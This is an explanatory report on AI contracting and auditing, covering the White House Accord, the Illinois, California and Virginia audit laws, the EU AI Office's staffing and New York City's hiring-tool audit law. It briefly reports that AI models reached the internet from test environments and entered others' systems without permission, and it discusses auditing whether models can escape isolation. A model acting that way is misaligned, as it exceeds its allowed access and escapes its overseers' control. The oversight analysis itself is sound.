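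Even a buyer as large as the US government depends on companies it has no contract with. When another company controls a model's retirement, the GSA contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to provide the replacement once it becomes available. The hospital's supplier could not honestly promise to keep an old model running if it rented that model from another company. Zava's example suggests the notice can still be long enough. Anthropic gave developers 61 days' warning that it would retire one of its models on 30 November 2026. OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation service to close on the same day, so a buyer that relied on it would also have needed a new way of testing.

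### Buyers who cannot change the terms

GSA has the bargaining power to make its clause override a supplier's standard terms, including "click-wrap" terms that a user accepts by pressing a button, as the law firm Wiley noted in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A small hospital or town council usually has to accept the supplier's terms or go without the product.

In *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) studied how British local councils deal with AI, focusing on services for children with special educational needs. Between June and August 2025 they interviewed 17 people, including policymakers, practitioners and technical specialists. One described councils as "sort of at the mercy of vendors". Councils could ask for a change to a product but had no guarantee of getting it in reasonable time. Another said that very few specialist firms served the local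 authority market, and that these firms wanted to add their own AI to their products and charge councils for it.

The interviewees were also short of the skills that the hospital's drafter needed. One cited a government review that found 2% of local public-sector staff had a background in digital technology or data, compared with 6% across the whole public sector. The researchers heard no shared language for error rates or the level of assurance a council should expect, and were told that council discussions rarely covered them. Such a council could win the right to test a product without knowing what to test. One participant said best practice was "only for councils with a certain amount of capacity".

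The study is limited as evidence about contracts because the researchers recruited participants through their own networks and then referrals, and asked about responsible use of AI in general without examining any contracts. The interviews show that people in councils feel they have too few skills and little power over suppliers, but not how often suppliers have refused a testing clause or which of the two problems is worse.

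Model clauses can save a small buyer some of the drafting. A network of European public buyers published an updated set in March 2025, with one version for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter one for other systems. The clauses supply the legal wording, but the parties fill in annexes about the particular system, so much of the technical work in the hospital's table remains. Zava recommends that private buyers borrow the structure of the GSA clause without assuming that they have GSA's bargaining power. A supplier that has already set up a way for federal agencies to test its system may be more willing to offer it to other buyers, although nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

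### Clauses that nobody enforces

The American cybersecurity precedent shows that suppliers can sign a contract without meeting its security requirements. The Department of Defense at first let suppliers self-certify that they met its requirements. In 2019 auditors checked nine contractors and found that they lacked many of the controls, including some of the most basic. Schoemaker also cites a 2022 survey of 300 defence suppliers in which 70% claimed compliance based on a self-assessment, but only 13% met the minimum requirements.

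NIST had set out the controls in detail, so vague wording can't explain most of this. A better explanation is that suppliers had little reason to expect a check. Checking was also expensive. The department estimated that a self-assessment cost a company about $14,300 a year, while an outside assessment with certification cost $37,000. It had planned outside checks for 221,286 suppliers, then cut the number to 78,085 after suppliers and government agencies objected to the burden. For these contracts, weak incentives and the cost of checking seem to have mattered at least as much as any shortage of people who could interpret the rules.

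The department also lacked trained people. Suppliers had to comply by 2017, but the department did not formally require training for its own staff until 2020, and in 2023 its inspector general found that staff were not consistently completing it. Schoemaker reports that giving every office the skills to assess technical controls proved unrealistic, so the department set up a specialist centre to do the assessments for all of them.

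A federal AI clause could fail in the same way. The GSA clause requires contractors to report a material violation within 72 hours, but a contractor that never looks for violations will have none to report. Agencies would have to run the tests they are entitled to run, and they would have many systems to cover. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) notes that federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", while the government was cutting its expert workforce.

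### The framework as a defence in court

Some American states have given companies another reason to follow the NIST framework by making compliance part of a legal defence. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bans certain uses of AI, such as systems intended to encourage self-harm. A company that discovers a violation through its own internal review can escape liability if it "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's guide to generative AI, a companion to the main framework, or with another recognised framework. Colorado's 2024 AI law, in its original form, offered a similar defence to companies that found and corrected a violation. It also required businesses using high-risk systems to run a risk-management programme that was "reasonable" given the NIST framework, the size of the business and the nature of the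 system.

With such general words, a company can't know in advance whether its defence will work. NIST's guide suggests about 200 actions. A company that has taken 150 of them might seem to comply substantially, unless one of those it skipped was the security testing that would have prevented the harm. The company's lawyers have to judge whether it has done enough and then defend that judgment.

In Texas, a company would first defend its use of the framework to the state's attorney general, who alone can enforce the law and must give the company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. Many disputes may therefore end privately, without a ruling to guide other companies. If a case reaches court, each side will probably bring its own expert to say what the framework requires, and a judge or jury with no technical training will choose between them. Federal judges have also had more interpreting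 to do since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended their deference to agencies' readings of the law, as Caputo describes.

The company's best evidence would be its own records. Mushahwar and Wagner list the evidence they think regulators and boards will want, including an inventory of models with their version numbers, independent test results, and logs that show when a system's behaviour has drifted. They believe most organisations would struggle to produce it today. A supplier that had followed the hospital's clause would already have dated test logs for each model version it had sold.

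## Turning a voluntary framework into an audit

A supplier's test logs will satisfy a customer who already trusts the supplier. Anyone else may wonder which tests are missing, and an auditor can find out for them. A weak contract clause mostly hurts the buyer who signed it, but a weak audit can mislead people who had no say in choosing the auditor.

An auditor needs criteria, a scope, access to evidence, competence, independence, and a conclusion to report. A voluntary framework may settle none of these, in which case somebody has to settle them before the audit can start.

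### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A White House statement in December listed SpaceX in place of xAI. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, since it is Trump's preferred term for it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

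The Accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It has four layers. Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator should each check that the controls work. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

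None of this is legally required. Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies and the White House announced some.

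| Layer | Date | What is still open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Which controls, and how strict |
| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Whether it can delay a release |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Qualifications, scope, access, and when the work ends |
| Board committee | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | What counts as complying with the Accord |

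Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December, even if the auditor took two years to report.

Even the sentence about hiring an auditor needs interpreting. As quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". It isn't clear whether the auditor, the internal team or both will do the monitoring. Stan's article assigns it to the auditors in the headline but to the internal team in the table. In September, the auditor's job was instead to assess whether the company's controls were working. An auditor needs staff at the company all year to monitor models, but might need only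 a few weeks there to assess controls.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for its controls. The auditor may therefore agree on a scope and fee without knowing what it will be judging, and the company will write the standards with the auditor already under contract.

### Where an auditor has to interpret

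The Accord's most concrete promise is that companies will make sure their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Anthropic had already reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own.

An auditor can't check whether something was "unintended", because nobody writes down everything a company's engineers intend. The auditor could check a narrower criterion, for example that test environments can connect only to addresses that a named engineer approved before the test. Two competent people with the network settings and the logs would usually agree on whether the company had met it. But a model could break into a computer at an approved address without violating the criterion. Whoever writes the criterion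 has to know enough about hacking to see that gap and decide whether to add another.

Who writes the criteria also limits what an auditor can conclude. If the company writes them, the auditor can confirm that the company kept its own rules, but not that the rules were good enough. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims, judge its practices against regulations and industry best practice, and be free to define their own measures. But two auditors who devise their own tests will produce reports that are hard to compare. Financial auditors have less of this problem because they have standardised measures.

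The scope of an audit raises a similar question, since an auditor can examine one model, a product built on it or the whole company. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole from one part tested in isolation. For instance, a model might refuse to help hackers in every test even though any engineer at the company could switch off its filters unnoticed. They want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The Accord names cyber, biological and chemical threats, so an auditor who kept to that list would leave out emotional dependence. California's and New York's laws on the most advanced models don't cover these social effects either, and the EU Code covers them only in part.

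When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access to a model that an ordinary customer has. Companies that allowed more usually did so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms were rarely public, and they could influence the timing and scope of the evaluation and what the evaluators published. An auditor with better access still has to judge whether it has seen enough. A missing log may be a clerical error or the record of a test that went wrong, and to notice that it is missing, the auditor has to know which logs such a system normally produces.

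Competence is hard to specify because an audit needs two kinds of people. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals, who have experience examining a company's controls and evidence. She thinks neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. A firm that lacks one kind can subcontract or join a consortium, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. Someone still has to judge whether the combined team is competent, and a company hiring its first AI auditor may not be well placed to do that.

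Whether an auditor is independent is clear in some cases but not in others. A firm that designed a company's controls shouldn't audit them, but it is less clear whether a firm that ran a two-day workshop on those controls last year should. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard terms stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and that people wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms. Each proposal needs a detail filled in, such as how long people should wait. Independence also depends on who pays the auditor. The Accord uses the word "independent" both for the outside auditor and for a committee of the company's own directors, who can't be independent of the company in the same sense.

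Most people will read only the audit's conclusion, and they tend to take it for more than it is. In financial auditing this is known as the "expectations gap". The public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise less than that. Conclusions about AI also go out of date quickly, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when any of them no longer holds. Someone would then have to judge whether each significant update breaks an assumption.

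Some of the confusion comes from what evaluators leave out of their reports. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the existing reports it examined omitted important details, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest or level of access. It draws on interviews with 10 experts to propose a standard summary to go with each evaluation, stating who did the work, what they covered, their methods and access, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the result.

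### Two audits that keep the same promise

Desai warns that two developers could both fulfil the Accord's commitment through assessments of very different rigour. In an invented example, two companies, Alder and Birch, use isolated environments to test how well their new models can hack. Both have promised that a model can't escape these environments, and both hire an outside auditor before the deadline.

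Alder's auditor spends a week reading documents and interviewing managers. Its report could truthfully say:

> We read 14 documents that the company gave us and interviewed three managers. The company has a written procedure for isolating its test environments. Its records show a sign-off for 11 of the 12 test runs in the last quarter. We did not examine any environment and have no opinion on whether the procedure works.

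Birch's auditor spends six weeks at the company. It gets the network settings, the raw logs, time with the engineers, and permission to attack the environments. Its report could say:

> We picked 40 of the company's 1,000 test environments at random and tried to reach the internet from each. We succeeded in two. The company corrected the fault everywhere, and we then tried another 40 and could not reach the internet from any of them. We did not examine the company's controls on biological or chemical risks. This conclusion lapses if the company changes its isolation software.

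Alder's report has some value. The missing sign-off is a real finding, and it took only a week to uncover. But Alder can now truthfully announce that an independent auditor has reviewed its safety controls, and few people will read as far as the report's last sentence. Desai describes the risk that customers may mistake narrow findings for an endorsement of the whole system.

Birch may even look worse, because a journalist who compared the two reports would find one missing signature at Alder and two security holes at Birch. An auditor who looks harder usually finds more, so a company that can choose the scope of its own audit has a reason to choose a narrow one.

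Birch's report also has limits. If 7% of the environments still leaked after the correction, the chance of picking 40 at random and finding no leak would be about 0.93^40, or 5%. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than about 7% leak, but that could still be up to 70 out of 1,000. The calculation also assumes that the auditor would have found every way out, and a model that hacks better than the auditor might find another. Neither report would support a claim that the company's models are safe.

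The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would make the difference between the two audits visible. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on what the company tells it and examines the company as a whole rather than mainly a particular system. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for all developers of the most advanced AI, and the next level as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

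Alder's review would probably fall short of even the lowest level. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach that level. Birch's auditor had the deeper access that the second level calls for, but it examined one control rather than the whole company, so reasonable people might grade its work differently. Readers would still learn much more from a grade than from the phrase "external auditor", but someone competent, ideally not the auditor, would have to award it.

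### Critics who sell audits

Some of the sharpest criticism of the Accord comes from people who sell audits. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. She complains that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She asks for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, transparent methods and independent checks on the quality of auditors' work. A commentary from A-LIGN, which also sells audits, is open about the commercial interest. According to Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a credible market protects the public and also protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them.

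Such rules would bring business to established firms and might keep out newcomers, including small groups of researchers who understand the models better than accountants do. That is a reason to be careful about the remedy, but a much weaker reason to doubt the complaint, which anyone can check against a two-page document.

Brundage and colleagues also have an interest in the proposal, since they include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which test or assess technology and could get more work if companies adopted it. Listed authors don't necessarily agree with everything in the paper, so the long author list is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks.

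Even qualified auditors would be limited by the tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview of American bills, executive actions and industry plans, describes assessing AI systems as an open technical and policy problem. Evaluations often don't reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and there is little agreement about which risks are most important.

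### What researchers call an audit

Much of the published work on AI auditing is still about designing audits. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, a review published in August 2026, examines audits of how the parts of an AI system interact with each other, with other systems and with the people around them. The review narrowed 4,259 documents to 58, of which 65.5% proposed or outlined an auditing method rather than applying an existing one. Only a minority mentioned an auditor, and most of those left out the auditor's position, qualifications and skills.

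The review compares these audits with those in aerospace, where an outside auditor follows an established standard and tests the whole system when the risk comes from the whole system. Fewer than 5% of the AI documents referred to an established standard or certification. Together they described more than 28 ways of auditing and 33 qualities to assess, from accuracy to trust. In nearly three quarters of them, people inside the organisation that owned the system did much of the auditing. The reviewers concluded that most of this work resembles evaluation more than formal auditing.

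An audit can measure something different from what its title suggests. In one example from the review, researchers set out to audit AI systems that classify melanoma, a skin cancer, but measured only how well the models performed. A hospital would also need to know what doctors do with the results. In another case, auditors of a hiring platform examined only one product because they couldn't get access to the others. They disclosed this and wrote that defining what they were not auditing was just as important as defining what they were.

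These figures reflect academic writing more than the audits that companies buy. The researchers searched scholarly databases in November 2024, and academics are more likely to publish a new method than a routine application of an old one. The review also covers only one type of audit. Still, a firm that took on an Accord audit today wouldn't find an established procedure in this literature. It would have to choose among dozens of methods and defend its choice, which takes more expertise than following a set procedure.

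### State laws on AI audits

Three American states passed laws in 2026 that deal with parts of the problem. The summary in the table comes from *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that commented on the wording of the Illinois bill and testified at hearings on the California bills.

| Law | What it does | What somebody still has to judge |
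| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year, with requirements on access, retention and publication | Who is able to do the audit |
| California SB 813 | Has a state agency convene working groups to set standards and procedures for auditors | What the standards should contain |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a state registry of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit | Whether a registered firm can assess a particular model |
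| Virginia HB 797 | Tells a legislative commission to study the licensing of auditors and recommend a law | Whether to license auditors, and on what terms |

Illinois has gone furthest in making audits compulsory. New York City had already required audits of AI hiring software, but the Illinois law is aimed at the companies that build the most advanced models. Those companies must also publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and internal governance, and update it every year. Auditors in Illinois will therefore be able to compare what a company does with a public document, which the Accord doesn't guarantee. But the company writes that document, so a developer that makes modest promises might pass the audit more easily than one that makes ambitious ones.

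Bramwell (2026) objects in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the statute requires an audit and "describes a profession that does not exist." It is true that auditors of advanced AI have no established licence or career path, although organisations like METR already do some of the work. The profession wouldn't have to be large. The chairs of the EU Code expected its safety chapter to cover at most 15 companies. If each needed its own audit team of ten, which is a guess, the total would be 150 people. Finding 150 people would be much easier than training the tens of thousands who audit company accounts, but AI companies want to hire many of the people who could do this work.

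California began with a registry of auditors, which will give buyers a list of names and the state someone to hold responsible. The value of a listing will depend on the standards, which working groups have to write. The NIST framework, which Transparency Coalition describes as the baseline for state lawmakers, won't help them much. It has no thresholds, so the groups will have to decide how much testing is enough. An auditor in Illinois could then use their standards too.

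Virginia is furthest from having any audits. If the commission works as intended, legislators should be considering a licensing bill in early 2027.

The coalition expects AI auditors to work like the big accounting firms, which stake their reputation on each set of accounts. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed after the fraud came to light. Andersen approved those accounts despite having a reputation to lose, so the threat of ruin isn't enough on its own, especially if outsiders can't tell a careful audit from a careless one until something goes wrong.

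### When the skill was there

When METR assessed Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, it had years of experience in testing models and internal data from the company, so a shortage of expertise was not the main difficulty. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

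Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR's staff could judge that evidence, but their readers largely have to take the estimate on trust. Even a skilled outside expert who suspected a mistake would have trouble finding it.

This was closer to an evaluation than to an audit, since METR was estimating a rate of progress, not deciding whether the company had met a criterion. It is still a useful case for planning audits because it shows the difference between what an auditor sees and what the public sees. Unlike Alder's auditor, who saw too little to judge whether the controls worked, METR could reach a conclusion but couldn't show the public its best evidence.

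METR also said that Anthropic's own risk report from August had understated the acceleration, a criticism that a company would not want its assessor to publish. This suggests that Anthropic did not control the result despite the redactions, and readers can give METR some credit for it even without seeing the data.

Changing who receives the full report might help more than training more assessors, which would not have made the redacted evidence public. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted version and giving the full report to the board, the executives and, in some cases, a regulator. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors would be a weaker reason to withhold material from a regulator that could keep it secret. But that regulator would need someone on staff who could tell from the data whether METR had interpreted it correctly.

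## New York City's audits of hiring software

Audits of the most advanced AI are too new for anyone to know how well they work. But since 2023, New York City has required audits of a less advanced kind, software that helps employers choose whom to hire. Academics and state auditors have studied the results.

Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in November 2021, covers "automated employment decision tools". These are programs, typically ones that rank CVs, that use machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank or recommend candidates, and that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days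 before using it on them.

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) sets fines of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses a tool without a valid audit is a separate violation. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rule and began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

### Calculating the impact ratio

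The audit compares how a tool treats men and women, people of different races and ethnicities, and combinations of these, such as Asian women. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool puts forward. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest group's rate to get that group's impact ratio.

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the tool puts forward 120 of the men and 66 of the women:

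selection rate for men = 120 / 400 = 30%

selection rate for women = 66 / 300 = 22%

impact ratio for women = 22 / 30 = 0.73

If the tool had selected both groups at the same rate, the ratio would be 1. American employment regulators use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The employer in this example could publish its ratio of 0.73 and keep using the tool, because the law "does not require any specific actions" after a bad result, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Other laws do prohibit discrimination, though, so a rejected applicant could use the published ratio as evidence in court.

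The formula is precise, but auditors have a lot of freedom over what goes into it. The Department has not set a standard for statistical significance or for the test data an auditor may use when real data is too thin. An auditor can also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, such as 13 Native Americans among the 700 applicants above. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors also decide how to get access to the tool and how to interpret their findings.

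If a tool scores candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can miss a large difference among the top scorers. If 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 40 candidates and 30 of them are men, 15% of the men and 5% of the women get an interview, a ratio of 0.33. A good auditor would probably report both ratios, but the rule requires only the first.

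### What "substantially" means

Under the Department's rule, a tool substantially assists a decision if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. An employer that gives the tool's score 50% of the weight and an interview 30% therefore needs an audit. Another employer could use the same software, give the score and the interview 40% each, and not need one. Many managers would struggle to put a percentage on the tool's influence. For example, someone who glances at a ranking before reading the CVs may not know how much it influenced her.

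Employers make this judgement themselves, and job applicants have no formal way to challenge it. Employers can also dispute whether a tool counts as machine learning. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) notes that a formula whose weights a person set by hand falls outside the definition, even if that person meant to discriminate.

Groves and colleagues analysed 46 public comments on the final round of rule-making, submitted in January 2023. Civil society groups frequently asked the Department to drop the "substantially assist" condition because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry commenters wanted to keep the condition, and the Department kept it. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

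### Looking for the audits

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search for employers' published audits as a job applicant would. The students checked 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After verifying the results and inviting corrections from employers, the researchers had audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

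The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool, or might be hiding a bad result. The researchers list seven possible explanations and call it "null compliance" when outsiders can't tell which one applies. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, so the law changed its behaviour without producing an audit.

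The published audits look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although some auditors said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market score below that. Auditors also described clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This can be rational, because a year of violations at $1,500 a day costs at most $547,500, and losing a discrimination case could cost much more.

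The study can't show how often employers reasoned this way. It also covered only the first months of enforcement, and its sample was skewed towards companies that hire Cornell graduates. Metaxa and co-authors (2025) later found 116 public audits from up to early November 2024. This is a clear increase, but still a small number for a city with many thousands of employers.

### What the auditors said

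Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024 and found little agreement about what an auditor was. Some interviewees prepared companies for an audit, some carried out audits, some advised on fixing the problems, and some certified that somebody else had done an audit properly. Several did more than one. One who prepared companies refused to be called an auditor because they believed auditors shouldn't give advice. Others saw no conflict between auditing and advising.

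The Department doesn't approve auditors. Some employers had early audits done by another department of their own organisation, which they considered independent. The rule excludes anyone who has an employment relationship with the employer, so this looks like a clear misreading that a regulator could have corrected without knowing anything about machine learning.

Getting data was often harder than analysing it. The law requires employers to have an audit, but the vendor usually holds the data, and some vendors resisted sharing it because they considered it proprietary or sensitive. Some employers had never recorded their applicants' sex or ethnicity. The city forbids auditors to guess these, but interviewees said people still inferred race from names. One client with no data on sex assumed a 50/50 split because that is roughly the split in the national population. One auditor said the guidance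 on sampling was so limited that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that would give "stellar results".

Auditors have a stake in their complaints about the law's narrow scope, because a broader law would bring them more work. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a companion report on the same interviews, also describes successes the auditors reported, including a standard test that every auditor could use and companies that adopted wider responsible-AI practices because of the law.

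### The state checks the city's work

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the Department's first two years of enforcement. The Department had looked at 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Nobody has established how many of these were actual violations. The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

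The Department acknowledged that it had limited in-house technical ability. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), the Department had arranged to get help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but did not consistently use it when deciding whether the law covered a tool. DLA Piper adds that the Department's staff did not use its enforcement workbook either.

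The Department mostly waited for complaints and received very few. An applicant who gets a rejection email usually can't tell whether software was involved. Applicants who did suspect it had trouble reaching the right office. When the state auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the Department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

The Department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that, because of limited resources, it had relied mainly on complaints. But a lack of evidence is not very reassuring when employers can exempt themselves without telling anyone. The Department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including consulting the technology office, reviewing audits more thoroughly, and asking for demonstrations of tools. It declined to research why complaints were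 so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations that the state had found.

Since then, the Department has gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given it more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) also reports a new Research and Analytics Division and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. If the Department starts finding more violations, it will be hard to know whether the extra staff or the more aggressive leader caused the increase.

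### How much of the failure was missing skill?

| What went wrong | Main cause | Would more skilled city staff have helped? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employers exempted their own tools | Narrow definition, left to employers to apply | Somewhat, by challenging doubtful claims |
| Employers kept bad audits private | Fear of lawsuits | Only if staff could inspect records |
| Applicants rarely complained | They couldn't see the tools, and the hotline misdirected calls | Hardly |
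| Auditors struggled to get data | Vendors held it and had no duty to share it | Hardly |
| The Department missed problems in published audits | Superficial reviews | Yes |

The Department's review of the 32 companies is the clearest case of missing skill, but even there the Department didn't use help that was available. The state auditors, who usually check how public bodies spend money, found far more problems in the same companies. A careful generalist with a checklist could probably have done much of this work. Even a perfect review of those 32 companies would have revealed nothing about the employers that published no audit.

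The best argument that skill mattered more than this concerns the word "substantially". Employers' readings prevailed partly because nobody at the city contested them. A specialist could have compared a tool's rankings with the list of people who got interviews. If an employer called the score a minor factor, but nearly everyone it interviewed came from the top tenth of the ranking, the specialist would have had good grounds to disagree. A few published decisions of that kind would have shown other employers which uses of a score counted as substantial.

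It is less clear whether the Department could have demanded those records. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report that the state auditors found it could enforce proactively and rarely did. If Wright and colleagues are right, specialists would often have lacked evidence. Either way, the narrow definition, the employers' discretion and the reliance on complaints seem to explain more of the failure than a lack of expertise does.

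Experience with Local Law 144 is only partial evidence about voluntary rules for advanced AI, because the law covers a very large number of employers, most of which rent their software. The few developers of the most advanced models build their own, so they can't easily claim to be out of scope or blame a vendor for withholding data.

Measurement is much harder for advanced models, however. Calculating an impact ratio takes one division, and there is a long-established rule of thumb for interpreting the result. Auditors have no comparable formula for judging whether a model is too good at hacking, so New York's experience probably understates how much skill matters for advanced AI. That experience gives more reason to worry about incentives, because some employers kept their audits private even though the law required publication and threatened daily fines. A developer that has only promised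 an audit would not face even those fines.

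## How many qualified people regulators have

New York City's enforcement agency acknowledged its limited technical ability, but it had to apply only one law to one kind of software. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the most advanced AI models on the European market, so a shortage of qualified staff there would matter much more. Journalists, politicians and the Commission itself have published staff figures for the Office that seem to contradict each other, mostly because they cover different groups of people.

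### Counting the AI Office's staff

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained powers to demand documents from developers of advanced models, request access to the models and evaluate them, with fines for companies that don't comply. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that would use these powers at 36 people. This appears to be the AI Safety unit, one of six in the Office. Some of the other units, such as "Excellence in AI and Robotics", have little to do with enforcement.

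The Commission's own figure is slightly higher. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that over 40 people worked in the AI Safety unit, out of more than 140 in the whole Office. She said most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. She answered before the new powers took effect, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A few people may have left since, or the two figures may treat temporary staff differently. The difference between 36 and 40 is much smaller than the error of mistaking the unit for the whole Office.

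The Regulation and Compliance unit also enforces the Act. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the two units together had 71 people when enforcement began and that the Commission expected to add about 40 posts across both during 2027. McNeil (2026) wrote in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Office was adding 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. That is hard to reconcile with 40 posts that would open only in 2027, so some of the 38 may have been planned posts.

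All these figures are well above the Office's early staffing. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 people in the whole Office, about 30 of them working specifically on implementing the Act. By November 2025 the European Commission listed more than 125 on its website.

### The first requests for information

The Office used its new powers within about three weeks, sending its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Virkkunen said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

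More than 30 companies received a request, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act a más de 30* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web that cites a Commission briefing on 1 September. Some requests covered the safety of the most advanced models. Others covered copyright and transparency, and went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the Office or had not published a summary of their training material. Companies whose models pose systemic risk also had to answer questions about their extra duties under Article 55. Companies can be fined for misleading answers.

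A small team can evidently reach many companies at once if the law makes the companies collect the evidence. The Office can send similar questions to 30 companies almost as easily as to one, and each company's lawyers and engineers then have to do the initial work. Mätzler, whose firm represents such companies, writes that the request was less simple than its title, "Simple request for information", suggested. His firm benefits if companies find the requests daunting, but he also deals with the Office first-hand.

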